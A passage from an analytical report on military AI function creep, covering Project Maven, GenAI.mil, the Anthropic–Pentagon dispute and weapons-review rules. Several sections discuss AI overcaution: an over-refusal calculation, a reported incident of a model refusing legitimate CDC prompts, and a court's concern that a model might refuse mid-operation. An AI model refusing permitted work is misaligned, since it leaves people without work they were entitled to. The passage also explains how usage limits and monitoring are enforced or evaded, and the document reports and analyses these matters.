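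Delay can give an enemy an advantage. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) gives the example of Akashteer, an Indian air-defence system that uses AI. India deployed it in 2024 before fully writing down the procedures for using it. This brought a short-term advantage, but doctrine lagged behind the system's use.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that smaller wars could add to this pressure. They hypothesise that urgency and scarce resources may lead governments or armed groups to deploy AI systems that are harder to control, and that a state worn down by a long war may hand intelligence, coordination and decision-making to AI because its own institutions can no longer cope. They call this the most speculative part of their paper and don't try to calculate the risk. They add that the effect could be smaller, or reversed, if AI supports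 human staff instead of replacing them.

Suppliers have their own reasons to encourage militaries to give a system more tasks. A company that sells licences earns more when more units use its software, and its engineers often know best what else the software could do. Their advice may be honest but still leave out the option of buying nothing.

Once people rely on a system, it also becomes harder to remove. After two years, the base may have reassigned its lookouts, and its staff may have forgotten how they used to find launch crews. The Pentagon allowed six months to remove Claude, which had been part of Maven for less than two years.

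Finally, each change can be too small to trigger a review. Suppose the rules require a review whenever a change raises expected harm by 10% or more, and the base makes 12 changes that each raise it by 9%. No review takes place, but expected harm is 2.8 times what it was. If the rules instead compared the system with the last reviewed version, the second change would trigger a review, because the total increase would be about 19%.

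### The Black Hawks over Iraq

People can also change how they work while a system's official task stays the same. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, calls this practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He used the idea to explain how two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, killing all 26 people aboard.

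After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies had barred Iraqi aircraft from the area to protect Kurdish refugees. Fighters patrolled this no-fly zone, and the crew of an AWACS, a large radar aircraft, tracked and directed the traffic. The weather was clear that day, and nearly all the equipment worked. No AI was involved, but each group relied on information that another was supposed to supply, a problem that AI systems also create.

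GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, sets out many of the rules. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, compares these rules with what crews did.

| Rule or plan | Practice by April 1994 | Effect that day |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters search the zone before other allied aircraft enter | Helicopters had an official exception for their frequent trips, but nobody had told the fighter pilots | The F-15 pilots expected no friendly helicopters |
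| Aircraft in the zone use its radio frequency and identification code | The helicopter crews kept the frequency and code for flights outside it | The helicopter crews couldn't hear the fighters |
| A separate AWACS controller takes over aircraft that enter the zone | The controller for the route to the zone kept the helicopters | The zone's controller didn't follow their flight |
| Fighter pilots report unknown aircraft to a commander aboard the AWACS | Some pilots believed they could decide for themselves if a threat was imminent | The pilots fired without asking |

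According to Leveson and colleagues, the helicopters had probably been kept with one controller to save effort. They usually flew only briefly in the zone and stayed near its edge, so transferring them to another controller and back seemed pointless. On 14 April they flew much deeper into the zone. The controller thought they were still near the edge, because he didn't recognise the code name for their destination and hadn't looked it up.

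Mountains then hid the helicopters from radar, and the symbol marking them disappeared from the AWACS screens. The lead F-15 pilot twice reported an unknown contact, but nobody on the AWACS mentioned friendly helicopters. He flew past once and mistook the Black Hawks, which were carrying extra fuel tanks, for Iraqi Hinds. When he asked his wingman to confirm, the wingman answered "tally two", which he later testified meant only that he could see two helicopters.

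ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* describes four stages in Snook's theory. Planners design rules for a situation in which everyone depends closely on everyone else. People follow the rules at first, even when daily work leaves them some slack, but gradually adapt them to the task at hand. An accident becomes most likely when the close dependence returns and the local habits no longer fit together. For the Black Hawks, a longer flight was enough to create these conditions.

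Snook attributes the failure to transfer the helicopters to a broken computer terminal, which interfered with communication between the two controllers. Leveson's team disagrees, arguing that controllers normally kept the helicopters even when sitting side by side. Their explanation of this failure relies more on drift than Snook's does.

Drift doesn't fully explain the shootdown, though. GAO found evidence that the F-15 pilots knew they had to report unknown aircraft. About a week earlier, a senior officer had reminded crews of this rule after other F-15 pilots initially ignored an order to break off an intercept. Officials also told GAO that the F-15 pilots had no reason to hurry, because the helicopters posed no threat to them. Better written procedures might not have stopped pilots who were eager to shoot.

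The plan was also out of date. When the operation's mission changed in September 1991, commanders eliminated the post that linked the Army helicopter headquarters with the Air Force, but they didn't update the operations plan or replace the link. Accidents like this can therefore happen because commanders don't update a plan, as well as because crews depart from it.

Departures from procedure can also make people safer. The head of an F-16 squadron obtained the helicopters' flight schedules on his own initiative, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet the helicopters. The F-15 squadron's leader didn't, because his pilots never flew such missions. The F-16 leader's initiative protected his squadron, but it also misled the overall commander, who attended the F-16 briefings and assumed that every squadron had the schedules.

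### Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

Maven is a better test of function creep because both its tasks and its users' habits have changed. Deputy defence secretary Robert Work started it with a Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He ordered a new team to field software that would detect and classify objects in drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State. If that succeeded, he wanted the team to bring similar technology into other areas of defence intelligence.

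The Project Maven team started with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Its chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, described a limited goal in the Department of Defense article *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The software would look for 38 classes of object, and he hoped it would let one analyst do two or three times as much work. He said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

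In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to give thousands of people at five combatant commands access to the Maven Smart System (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 the system had more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

| Date | Tasks | Users and permissions | Money |
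|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Label objects in drone video and alert analysts | A six-person team supplies intelligence analysts | About $70 million at first |
| 2024 | Support targeting for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen | Planned access for thousands at five commands | Five-year contract with a $480 million ceiling |
| 2025 | Continued targeting and intelligence work | Wider military use | Ceiling raised to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 |
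| February–April 2026 | Recommend targets and weapons in Iran | Officials say humans make the final decisions | Same ceiling |
| September 2026 | Also logistics, readiness, budgeting data and simulation | More than 100,000 users | Same ceiling |
| October 2026 | Also Marine Corps situation reports | Marine Corps commands at every level can get accounts | Same ceiling |

The dollar figures aren't directly comparable. The $70 million is the initial funding for the whole project, according to *Project Maven*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki and a weak source. The later figures are the most the Pentagon can spend under one supplier's contract, and actual spending may be lower.

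Maven's spread from drone video to other kinds of intelligence was an authorised extension, because Robert Work had planned it from the start. Recommending weapons was a larger change, because it took Maven beyond intelligence and into command. The Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises are some evidence that this change was assessed, but practice targets couldn't show how well a hurried staff would spot an old error in a list of real targets.

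Pentagon officials credit Maven with helping to identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the Iran war, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*. Officials can still argue that Cukor was right about target selection, because a person makes the final choice. But what Maven is permitted to decide has changed much less than the work it does. A rule that a human must approve each strike doesn't limit how many earlier steps the software takes over.

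The additions in September 2026 could affect the choice of weapons, although they look less dangerous because a budget error does not directly kill anyone. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that the Iran war showed the Pentagon's AI chief a need for better information about munitions stocks. Maven reportedly also uses stock data when it recommends weapons. If a clerk's error made a small bomb appear out of stock, the software might suggest a larger one. A reviewer who looked only at the logistics task could easily miss this.

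Maven is also becoming harder to replace. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military used for data analysis. The Marine Corps now submits situation reports through a Maven application instead of a manual procedure, so a long outage could interrupt routine reporting as well as targeting.

Until recently, only selected Marine units could use Maven, and only on a classified network. From 1 October 2026, a new licence allowed personnel at any level of the listed commands to get accounts on every network they were already cleared to use. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* reports that the service told commands to name someone to lead the work, but planned to publish an updated implementation plan separately. Accounts therefore became available before the new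 plan. The Marines had earlier guidance, and security clearances still limited what each person could see, but a clearance to read secret data doesn't show that someone knows when to doubt a recommendation.

### GenAI.mil and the January 2026 strategy

Unlike Maven, GenAI.mil never had a definite first task to measure its growth against. The Pentagon announced this portal for commercial AI models in December 2025 and intended it for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. That figure doesn't measure how many people use it.

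Google's Gemini was the first model on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026, while a contract dispute stopped the planned addition of Claude (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The military version of ChatGPT is for unclassified, document-heavy work, including planning, policy, logistics and administration. Users can also build custom versions, for example to help fill in travel forms.

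All three models were approved to handle sensitive unclassified data. The approval covers data security, not accuracy, so an approved model can still summarise a document wrongly. A staff officer can move from using a model for travel forms to using it for evacuation plans under the same security approval, even though an error there would have much worse consequences.

The Pentagon's AI strategy encourages this kind of wide use. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth set a target of giving military users the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to add language allowing "any lawful use" to contracts for AI services. He also created a board that could waive internal, but not statutory, requirements that slowed AI projects.

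The speed target is ambitious because the Pentagon can take up to 18 months to authorise a new system for use. Officials are reviewing that process. They could save time without losing much by approving the portal once and then changing the models inside it. But if three suppliers each released a new model every three months, users would receive 12 a year. A unit that had carefully tested one model for a task would soon be using another, which might make different mistakes.

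The contract language limits use but doesn't require anyone to assess the uses it allows. It may be lawful for an officer to ask a chatbot to summarise reports about a building, even if nobody has measured how often its summaries leave out civilians. In the Pentagon's favour, a supplier often can't see how the military uses its model, so a contract may be a poor place to settle these details. The military's own weapons and legal reviews still apply, but they don't cover every summary that might influence a strike.

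An official portal can also reduce unexamined use. Kreps describes "shadow" adoption, in which units adopt commercial or open-source tools outside formal channels. Soldiers did this with consumer GPS devices in the 1990s. The devices proved useful but initially bypassed standard training and maintenance. Kreps wants commanders to offer approved AI tools for common tasks so soldiers have less reason to use public ones. If GenAI.mil draws soldiers away from unapproved chatbots, commanders may learn more about how their units use AI even as total use grows.

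### When use shrinks or stops

Growth isn't inevitable. Kreps points out that long testing, disputes between services and slow changes in doctrine kept early laser-guided bombs and the US Navy's first attempts at networked battle management in limited trials or minor roles for years. Both eventually became central to operations, so these cases mainly show that growth can be delayed.

A system's military role can also shrink, as Telegram's did in Ukraine. Soldiers had used the messaging app to coordinate because it was convenient. In September 2024 the government banned it on state-issued devices, warning that Russian forces could exploit it to track movements or adjust missile strikes. The ban covered only those devices, so it reduced official use more reliably than use on soldiers' own phones.

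Commanders can also reverse practical drift. Within 24 hours of the Black Hawk shootdown, they had changed the rules of engagement, added helicopter flight times to the daily orders for aircrews and defined the AWACS crew's duties more clearly. But helicopter pilots had complained six months before the shootdown that fighters were locking their radars onto them too often, and new radios arrived only after the accident.

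In these examples, militaries used a system less or improved their practices after an accident or once an enemy could exploit the system. The exception is the older data systems that Maven replaced, which declined because their work moved elsewhere. None of these changes is known to have started with a routine review. That may be partly because an accident is more likely to become public than a reviewer's quiet refusal of a bad extension, which leaves nothing to investigate.

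A more basic objection is that a general-purpose tool is supposed to acquire new uses. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, criticises Koops and others for treating function creep as an exception. It argues that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, and warns that people should expect rights violations when organisations repurpose these systems. Someone who welcomes adaptation could agree that this ability is a core feature and conclude that constant review would make the tools useless.

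New uses can also save lives. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a feature to look for reasons to disqualify a target. A rule against all new uses would have blocked that feature.

Reviewing every new use would be impractical. If each of Maven's 100,000 users found one new use a year and each review took two hours, the reviews would take 200,000 hours a year, or about 110 people working full-time. If only 1% of the new uses could affect a strike, a team of about 22 could spend 40 hours on each of those. The team would still have to recognise that 1%, which might include a munitions spreadsheet that the targeting software reads.

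## Can a developer keep its model within agreed uses?

A developer can also try to keep a model's tasks from expanding by getting the military to agree in advance on what the model won't do. Such an agreement limits use only if someone can notice a breach and has the power to stop it.

Developers have four main ways to limit how their models are used. A contract binds the organisations that sign it. A usage policy lists the uses the developer forbids, and customers accept it when they buy access. Trained refusals are part of the model, because the developer rewarded it during training for declining certain requests. Hosting the model lets a developer read requests and close accounts, and a developer that doesn't host it may still decide whether a customer gets newer versions.

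An integrator, a company that builds other firms' products into a larger system, often stands between the developer and the user. Palantir was the integrator for Claude in Maven. The table shows how an integrator and a classified network can affect each limit.

| Limit | Who can observe a breach | Who can enforce the limit | With an integrator and a classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The customer, and the developer if it has a right to inspect | Either party, by ending the contract or going to court | The developer's contract may be with the integrator, and the evidence may be secret |
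| Usage policy | The developer, if it can read requests | The developer, by warning or banning a user | The integrator accepts the policy, but the officer at the keyboard may never have read it |
| Trained refusals | The user sees each refusal, but nobody may notice a forbidden request that gets an answer | Nobody has to act, since the refusal is automatic | Refusals still happen, but the developer may not hear of them |
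| Hosting and updates | Whoever runs the servers | Whoever runs the servers, while the developer can withhold new versions | The military or its cloud provider runs the servers |

Anthropic could ban the Iran-linked account because it could see what the customer was doing. It could not see the Pentagon's classified work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, but Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a deployed model. The court therefore described the usage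 policy for Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit".

### Why refusals can't do the whole job

Trained refusals work on any network, but whether a use is forbidden often depends on facts outside the prompt. Suppose a program prompts a model to rank ten vehicles by how closely they resemble a rocket launcher. The model is a decision aid if an officer reviews the ranking before anyone fires, but it is part of an autonomous weapon if the program sends the top vehicle's position straight to an armed drone. The prompt can be identical in both cases. A request to summarise one American's movements also looks the same whether it is the only such request or one of a million.

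A developer could train the model to refuse anything that might be forbidden, but then it would refuse a lot of legitimate work. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 requests are forbidden, and the model refuses 90% of those and 0.5% of the rest. It would refuse nine forbidden requests and about 500 legitimate ones. Most officers would see only legitimate requests refused, and they would soon ask for a different model.

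A similar problem occurred on a small scale in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix it. The Pentagon's lawyers later cited the incident as evidence that Claude might fail in an emergency.

### From a contract dispute to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the usage policy for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

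In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", which Hegseth's January strategy memorandum later made a standard contract term. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might do. He also thought AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated.

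These exclusions left the military a lot of freedom. Much of Claude's reported work in Iran, such as summarising intelligence and helping to rank targets, seems to have been within the terms as long as a person made the final decision.

The Pentagon also denied wanting either use. In February, spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and didn't want autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore largely about who would define the limits and grant exceptions.

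Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in a meeting on 4 December 2025 that officials should call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A Patriot crew with less than 10 seconds to decide wouldn't have time to call. But the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

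On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the military couldn't do without it.

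Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

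### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: left the designation in force |
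| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |

Both cases raised the question of what a developer can do to a model after delivering it. In a memo supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it had no technical means to do either, and the government didn't rebut this evidence. Government lawyers then argued that the company could secretly alter a model before delivery.

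In its April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit asked both sides to address this question. It noted that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates and that Claude contained built-in safeguards. In August the district court found that Claude doesn't receive updates the way ordinary software does. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it for use.

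How much those tests can find is disputed. According to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), government lawyers argued that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon can't evaluate them like physical hardware. The concern is reasonable because a test can easily miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

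The government said a lack of trust set Anthropic apart. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, concluded that officials were mainly punishing the company for criticising them in public. She noted that they had continued to negotiate with Anthropic and were discussing work on Mythos, its model for finding security flaws. She ruled that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose these penalties.

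The Washington court gave the Pentagon much more deference. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the majority found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that lives might be lost. In the majority's view, this risk was enough under the 2018 law, even if Anthropic meant no harm. The dissenting judge thought the law also required malicious intent.

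The majority relied partly on the refusals at another agency. It also relied on evidence that Anthropic had claimed a potential operation would violate its terms. The district court described what seems to be the same episode differently. In its account, an Anthropic executive commented to a software vendor on Claude's use in an operation, and Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about law, ethics or Claude's abilities.

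On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the decision, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

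There was no sign of a decision by 4 December 2026, so the designation under the 2018 law remained in force. It stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but not in other work. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a CNBC interview of 20 November in which Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He also said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are broader than the two exclusions in the court record, though he may have meant the stricter policy for commercial customers.

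### What other suppliers accepted

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX to use their AI on classified networks. A person familiar with one company's agreement told the news agency AP, which didn't name the company, that the agreement called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. The person said it also required the military to use the tools in ways consistent with constitutional rights.

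OpenAI's published limits sound even closer to Anthropic's. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's July statement that its contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and "high-stakes automated decisions".

The Pentagon may have accepted these terms after rejecting Anthropic's because of how they are worded, though the full contracts aren't public. A ban on directing autonomous weapons could apply in every case, or only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. Under the narrower version, officials could loosen the limit by changing their own policy. "Human oversight" is also vague, since it could mean that a person must approve each action or only that a person monitors the system and can intervene.

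Amodei suspected that OpenAI's protections were weak. In a leaked internal memo, he called the reported "safety layer" in OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater". He was describing a competitor, so his opinion isn't good evidence of what the contract required.

Nvidia and Reflection make models that anyone can download and modify. A military with its own copy can usually train it further to remove refusals, so the developer may have little control beyond the licence.

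Companies can also change their own policies without anyone else's consent, whereas changing a contract normally requires both parties to agree. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed that phrase but kept a ban on using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. In 2018, after employees protested, Google decided not to renew its Project Maven contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, and 15 months later it was among the Pentagon's classified suppliers.

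### Who should decide?

The strongest argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. After the D.C. Circuit left the designation in force in April, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported.

The military also needs tools that work when it expects them to. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. If each of seven suppliers had its own exclusions, a headquarters that switched models during an operation might find that the new supplier prohibited a task the previous one allowed.

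In Anthropic's favour, a developer has usually tested its model more than anyone else. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposed limits came from knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that he wasn't questioning its military expertise. He also offered to help move the work to another supplier. Declining to sell a product for one purpose gives a developer much less power than a veto over military operations would, because the customer can buy from someone else.

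Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, so it might not know whether the model performed better or worse in the field than in the company's own tests.

The legal argument is strongest on surveillance. Suppose a clerk takes an hour to compile a file on one person from location and browsing records that an agency can lawfully buy. About 550 clerks would need a year to compile a million files. If a model took a minute per file, 1,000 copies running at once would finish in about 17 hours. A law that seemed adequate when mass surveillance required hundreds of clerks might offer little protection once a model could do the work.

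The Pentagon also partly defines what is "lawful", at least for weapons, because its main rules on autonomy are in a department directive rather than a statute. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a brief from 17 former national security officials. They wrote that the department had neither explained why it should have a mass domestic surveillance capability nor reconciled lethal autonomous weapons with American commitments on international law.

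A law banning or restricting the two uses would answer the best arguments on both sides, because elected representatives would have made the decision and the same rule would apply to every supplier. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. Until Congress acts, a company's refusal may be one of the few outside checks on a use that is legal but reckless. The former officials warn that the ruling weakens this check. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their argument that no company can promise safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation.

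### How enforceable were the limits?

Anthropic's best defence against the sabotage claim was that it could neither see nor interfere with what the military did with Claude during an operation. This was also evidence that it couldn't enforce its policy. If a unit had connected Claude to a weapon that fired without human approval, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from a partner, a leak or the news. There is no public evidence that any unit did so.

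Anthropic could refuse to sign a new contract or supply the next model. That gave it some influence while the Pentagon depended on Claude, but less as officials found replacements. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). He expected to finish the move by the end of the month, but no public confirmation has followed.

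Michael also said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Having several suppliers makes the Pentagon less vulnerable if one model falls behind or breaks down, and it also lets the Pentagon move a task to another model when a developer objects. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the two excluded uses, but the military could still try them with another model.

A buyer that runs its own servers still depends partly on the developer. Poland signed a five-year deal for Palantir's Maven on 27 November 2026, worth about $300 million. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* reports the defence minister's promise that the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces, but notes that this doesn't settle who updates the software or what Poland would do if it wanted to leave early. Poland may still need Palantir to repair the software its officers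 use to choose targets, even if Palantir can't see which targets they choose.

An independent inspector inside the classified network could make limits easier to enforce without giving the developer access to military secrets. Claude Gov already recorded risk scores that Anthropic couldn't read. An inspector with the right clearance could have read them and sampled the prompts behind the highest scores. To find out whether Claude was directing an autonomous weapon, though, the inspector would also need the strike records, including who approved each attack and how long each approval took.

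## How can testing and approval be tied to the setting of use?

An inspector with access to strike records could find out how a unit had used a system, but would also need to know which uses had been tested and approved to judge whether the unit should have used it that way. Contracts with developers cover little of this, and the EU AI Act excludes military systems, so these decisions are mostly left to the armed forces' own rules on testing, legal review and safety.

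### What the Pentagon directive covers

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, DoDD 3000.09, requires realistic tests of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. The tests have to give enough confidence that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts, and that it will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it has to stop or get more input from its operator.

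Once the weapon is in service, changes need further tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. The weapon's owners also have to watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.

Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The officials approving fielding must verify that crews can exercise appropriate judgement, that tests covered likely enemy actions, and that somebody is monitoring changes in the weapon's environment, data and use. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version.

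These triggers cover many of the changes that can make an unchanged model riskier. They don't include a sharp fall in the share of real threats, though officials could treat that as a new environment.

However, many weapons skip the senior review because semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons for local defence are exempt. Before the Department of Defense replaced the text in 2023, the local-defence exemption covered only the static defence of crewed installations and the onboard defence of crewed platforms. It now also covers networked defence, where the weapon can be some distance from the base it protects, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and officials are supposed to document why the exemption applies.

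It is unclear whether any weapon has ever gone through the senior review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to, and Breaking Defense (2023) could not establish that any had done so since. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or designers had kept to the exempt categories. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises a clause that lets the deputy defence secretary waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

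A separate program that only recommends targets may fall outside the directive. Just Security adds that nobody knows how the directive would classify "agentic" software that plans and carries out several steps of an operation.

The White House ordered an updated directive for September, but there was no public sign of it by early December 2026. The same order requires a review of the directive every year.

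### Is software that recommends targets a means of warfare?

The main international duty to review weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, although the Pentagon directive requires legal reviews when the department buys or modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

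Reviewers normally consider how a state expects to use the weapon. They might approve a drone detector as a warning device without considering what happens when it controls a gun. The protocol doesn't set a timetable for repeating reviews or require states to publish them, and few states publish theirs. Outsiders therefore can't measure how many unlawful uses the reviews have prevented.

Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends a target is a "means or method of warfare". The case for including it is that a recommendation can determine who dies. A review of the Tomahawk missiles that hit the school in Minab would examine a precise weapon that is lawful to use against military targets, but it would not examine the database or targeting software behind the strike.

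The case against requiring weapons reviews for decision-support software is that almost any information can influence an attack. If a ranked target list needs a review, it is hard to explain why a map, a weather forecast or a spreadsheet of bomb stocks doesn't. Weapons reviewers also ask whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature or causes unnecessary suffering, and those questions are easier to apply to a missile than to a summary. Commanders already have a separate duty to take precautions before each attack, whatever software they use.

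Commanders can't easily discover a model's error rate in the minutes before a strike, though, so their duty doesn't replace an advance review. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower test. A system would need extra oversight if it relies on machine learning that brings specific risks, such as failing in unfamiliar places, and if it supports or advises on decisions about using lethal force. That would cover Maven's target recommendations but not a paper map. The munitions spreadsheet is still a difficult case. No government is known to have adopted this test.

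### Who may accept a hazard?

Besides the legal review of whether a use is lawful, safety engineers assess how likely it is to cause an accident. The Pentagon directive refers them to Military Standard 882E, a general system safety method used for vehicles and aircraft as well as software. They list the ways a system could cause accidental harm, rate each hazard, reduce it and test whether the reduction worked. An official with the right authority must then accept any remaining risk. Engineers keep the list up to date throughout the system's life.

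The rating combines a hazard's severity with its probability. A hazard that could kill someone counts as catastrophic. The table shows how the standard rates a catastrophic hazard, using the standard's suggested probabilities over the life of one item, and who usually has to accept the risk.

| Chance over the item's life | Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000 | High | The service's head of acquisition |
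| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Less than 1 in a million | Medium | The programme manager |

A representative of the system's users also has to agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

Suppose the quiet base's detector controls a gun. Over the gun's life, the detector examines 40,000 friendly objects, 400 of them crewed aircraft, and wrongly flags 0.1% of friendly objects. If the gun fires at everything the detector flags, the chance of at least one shot at a crewed aircraft is 1 − 0.999^400, or about 33%. Even if only one shot in ten brought an aircraft down, the risk would be high. To bring the chance of a shot below one in 1,000, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate for crewed aircraft from one in 1,000 to about one in 400,000.

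Better image recognition alone is unlikely to achieve that. The base could add a transponder check or stop the gun from pointing at the flight path. Under the standard, engineers should first try to eliminate a hazard through design, then reduce it with design changes and safety devices. Warnings come next, and procedures and training come last. Patriot's developers did roughly the opposite when they left an automatic mode in the system and relied on written guidance to keep crews from using it.

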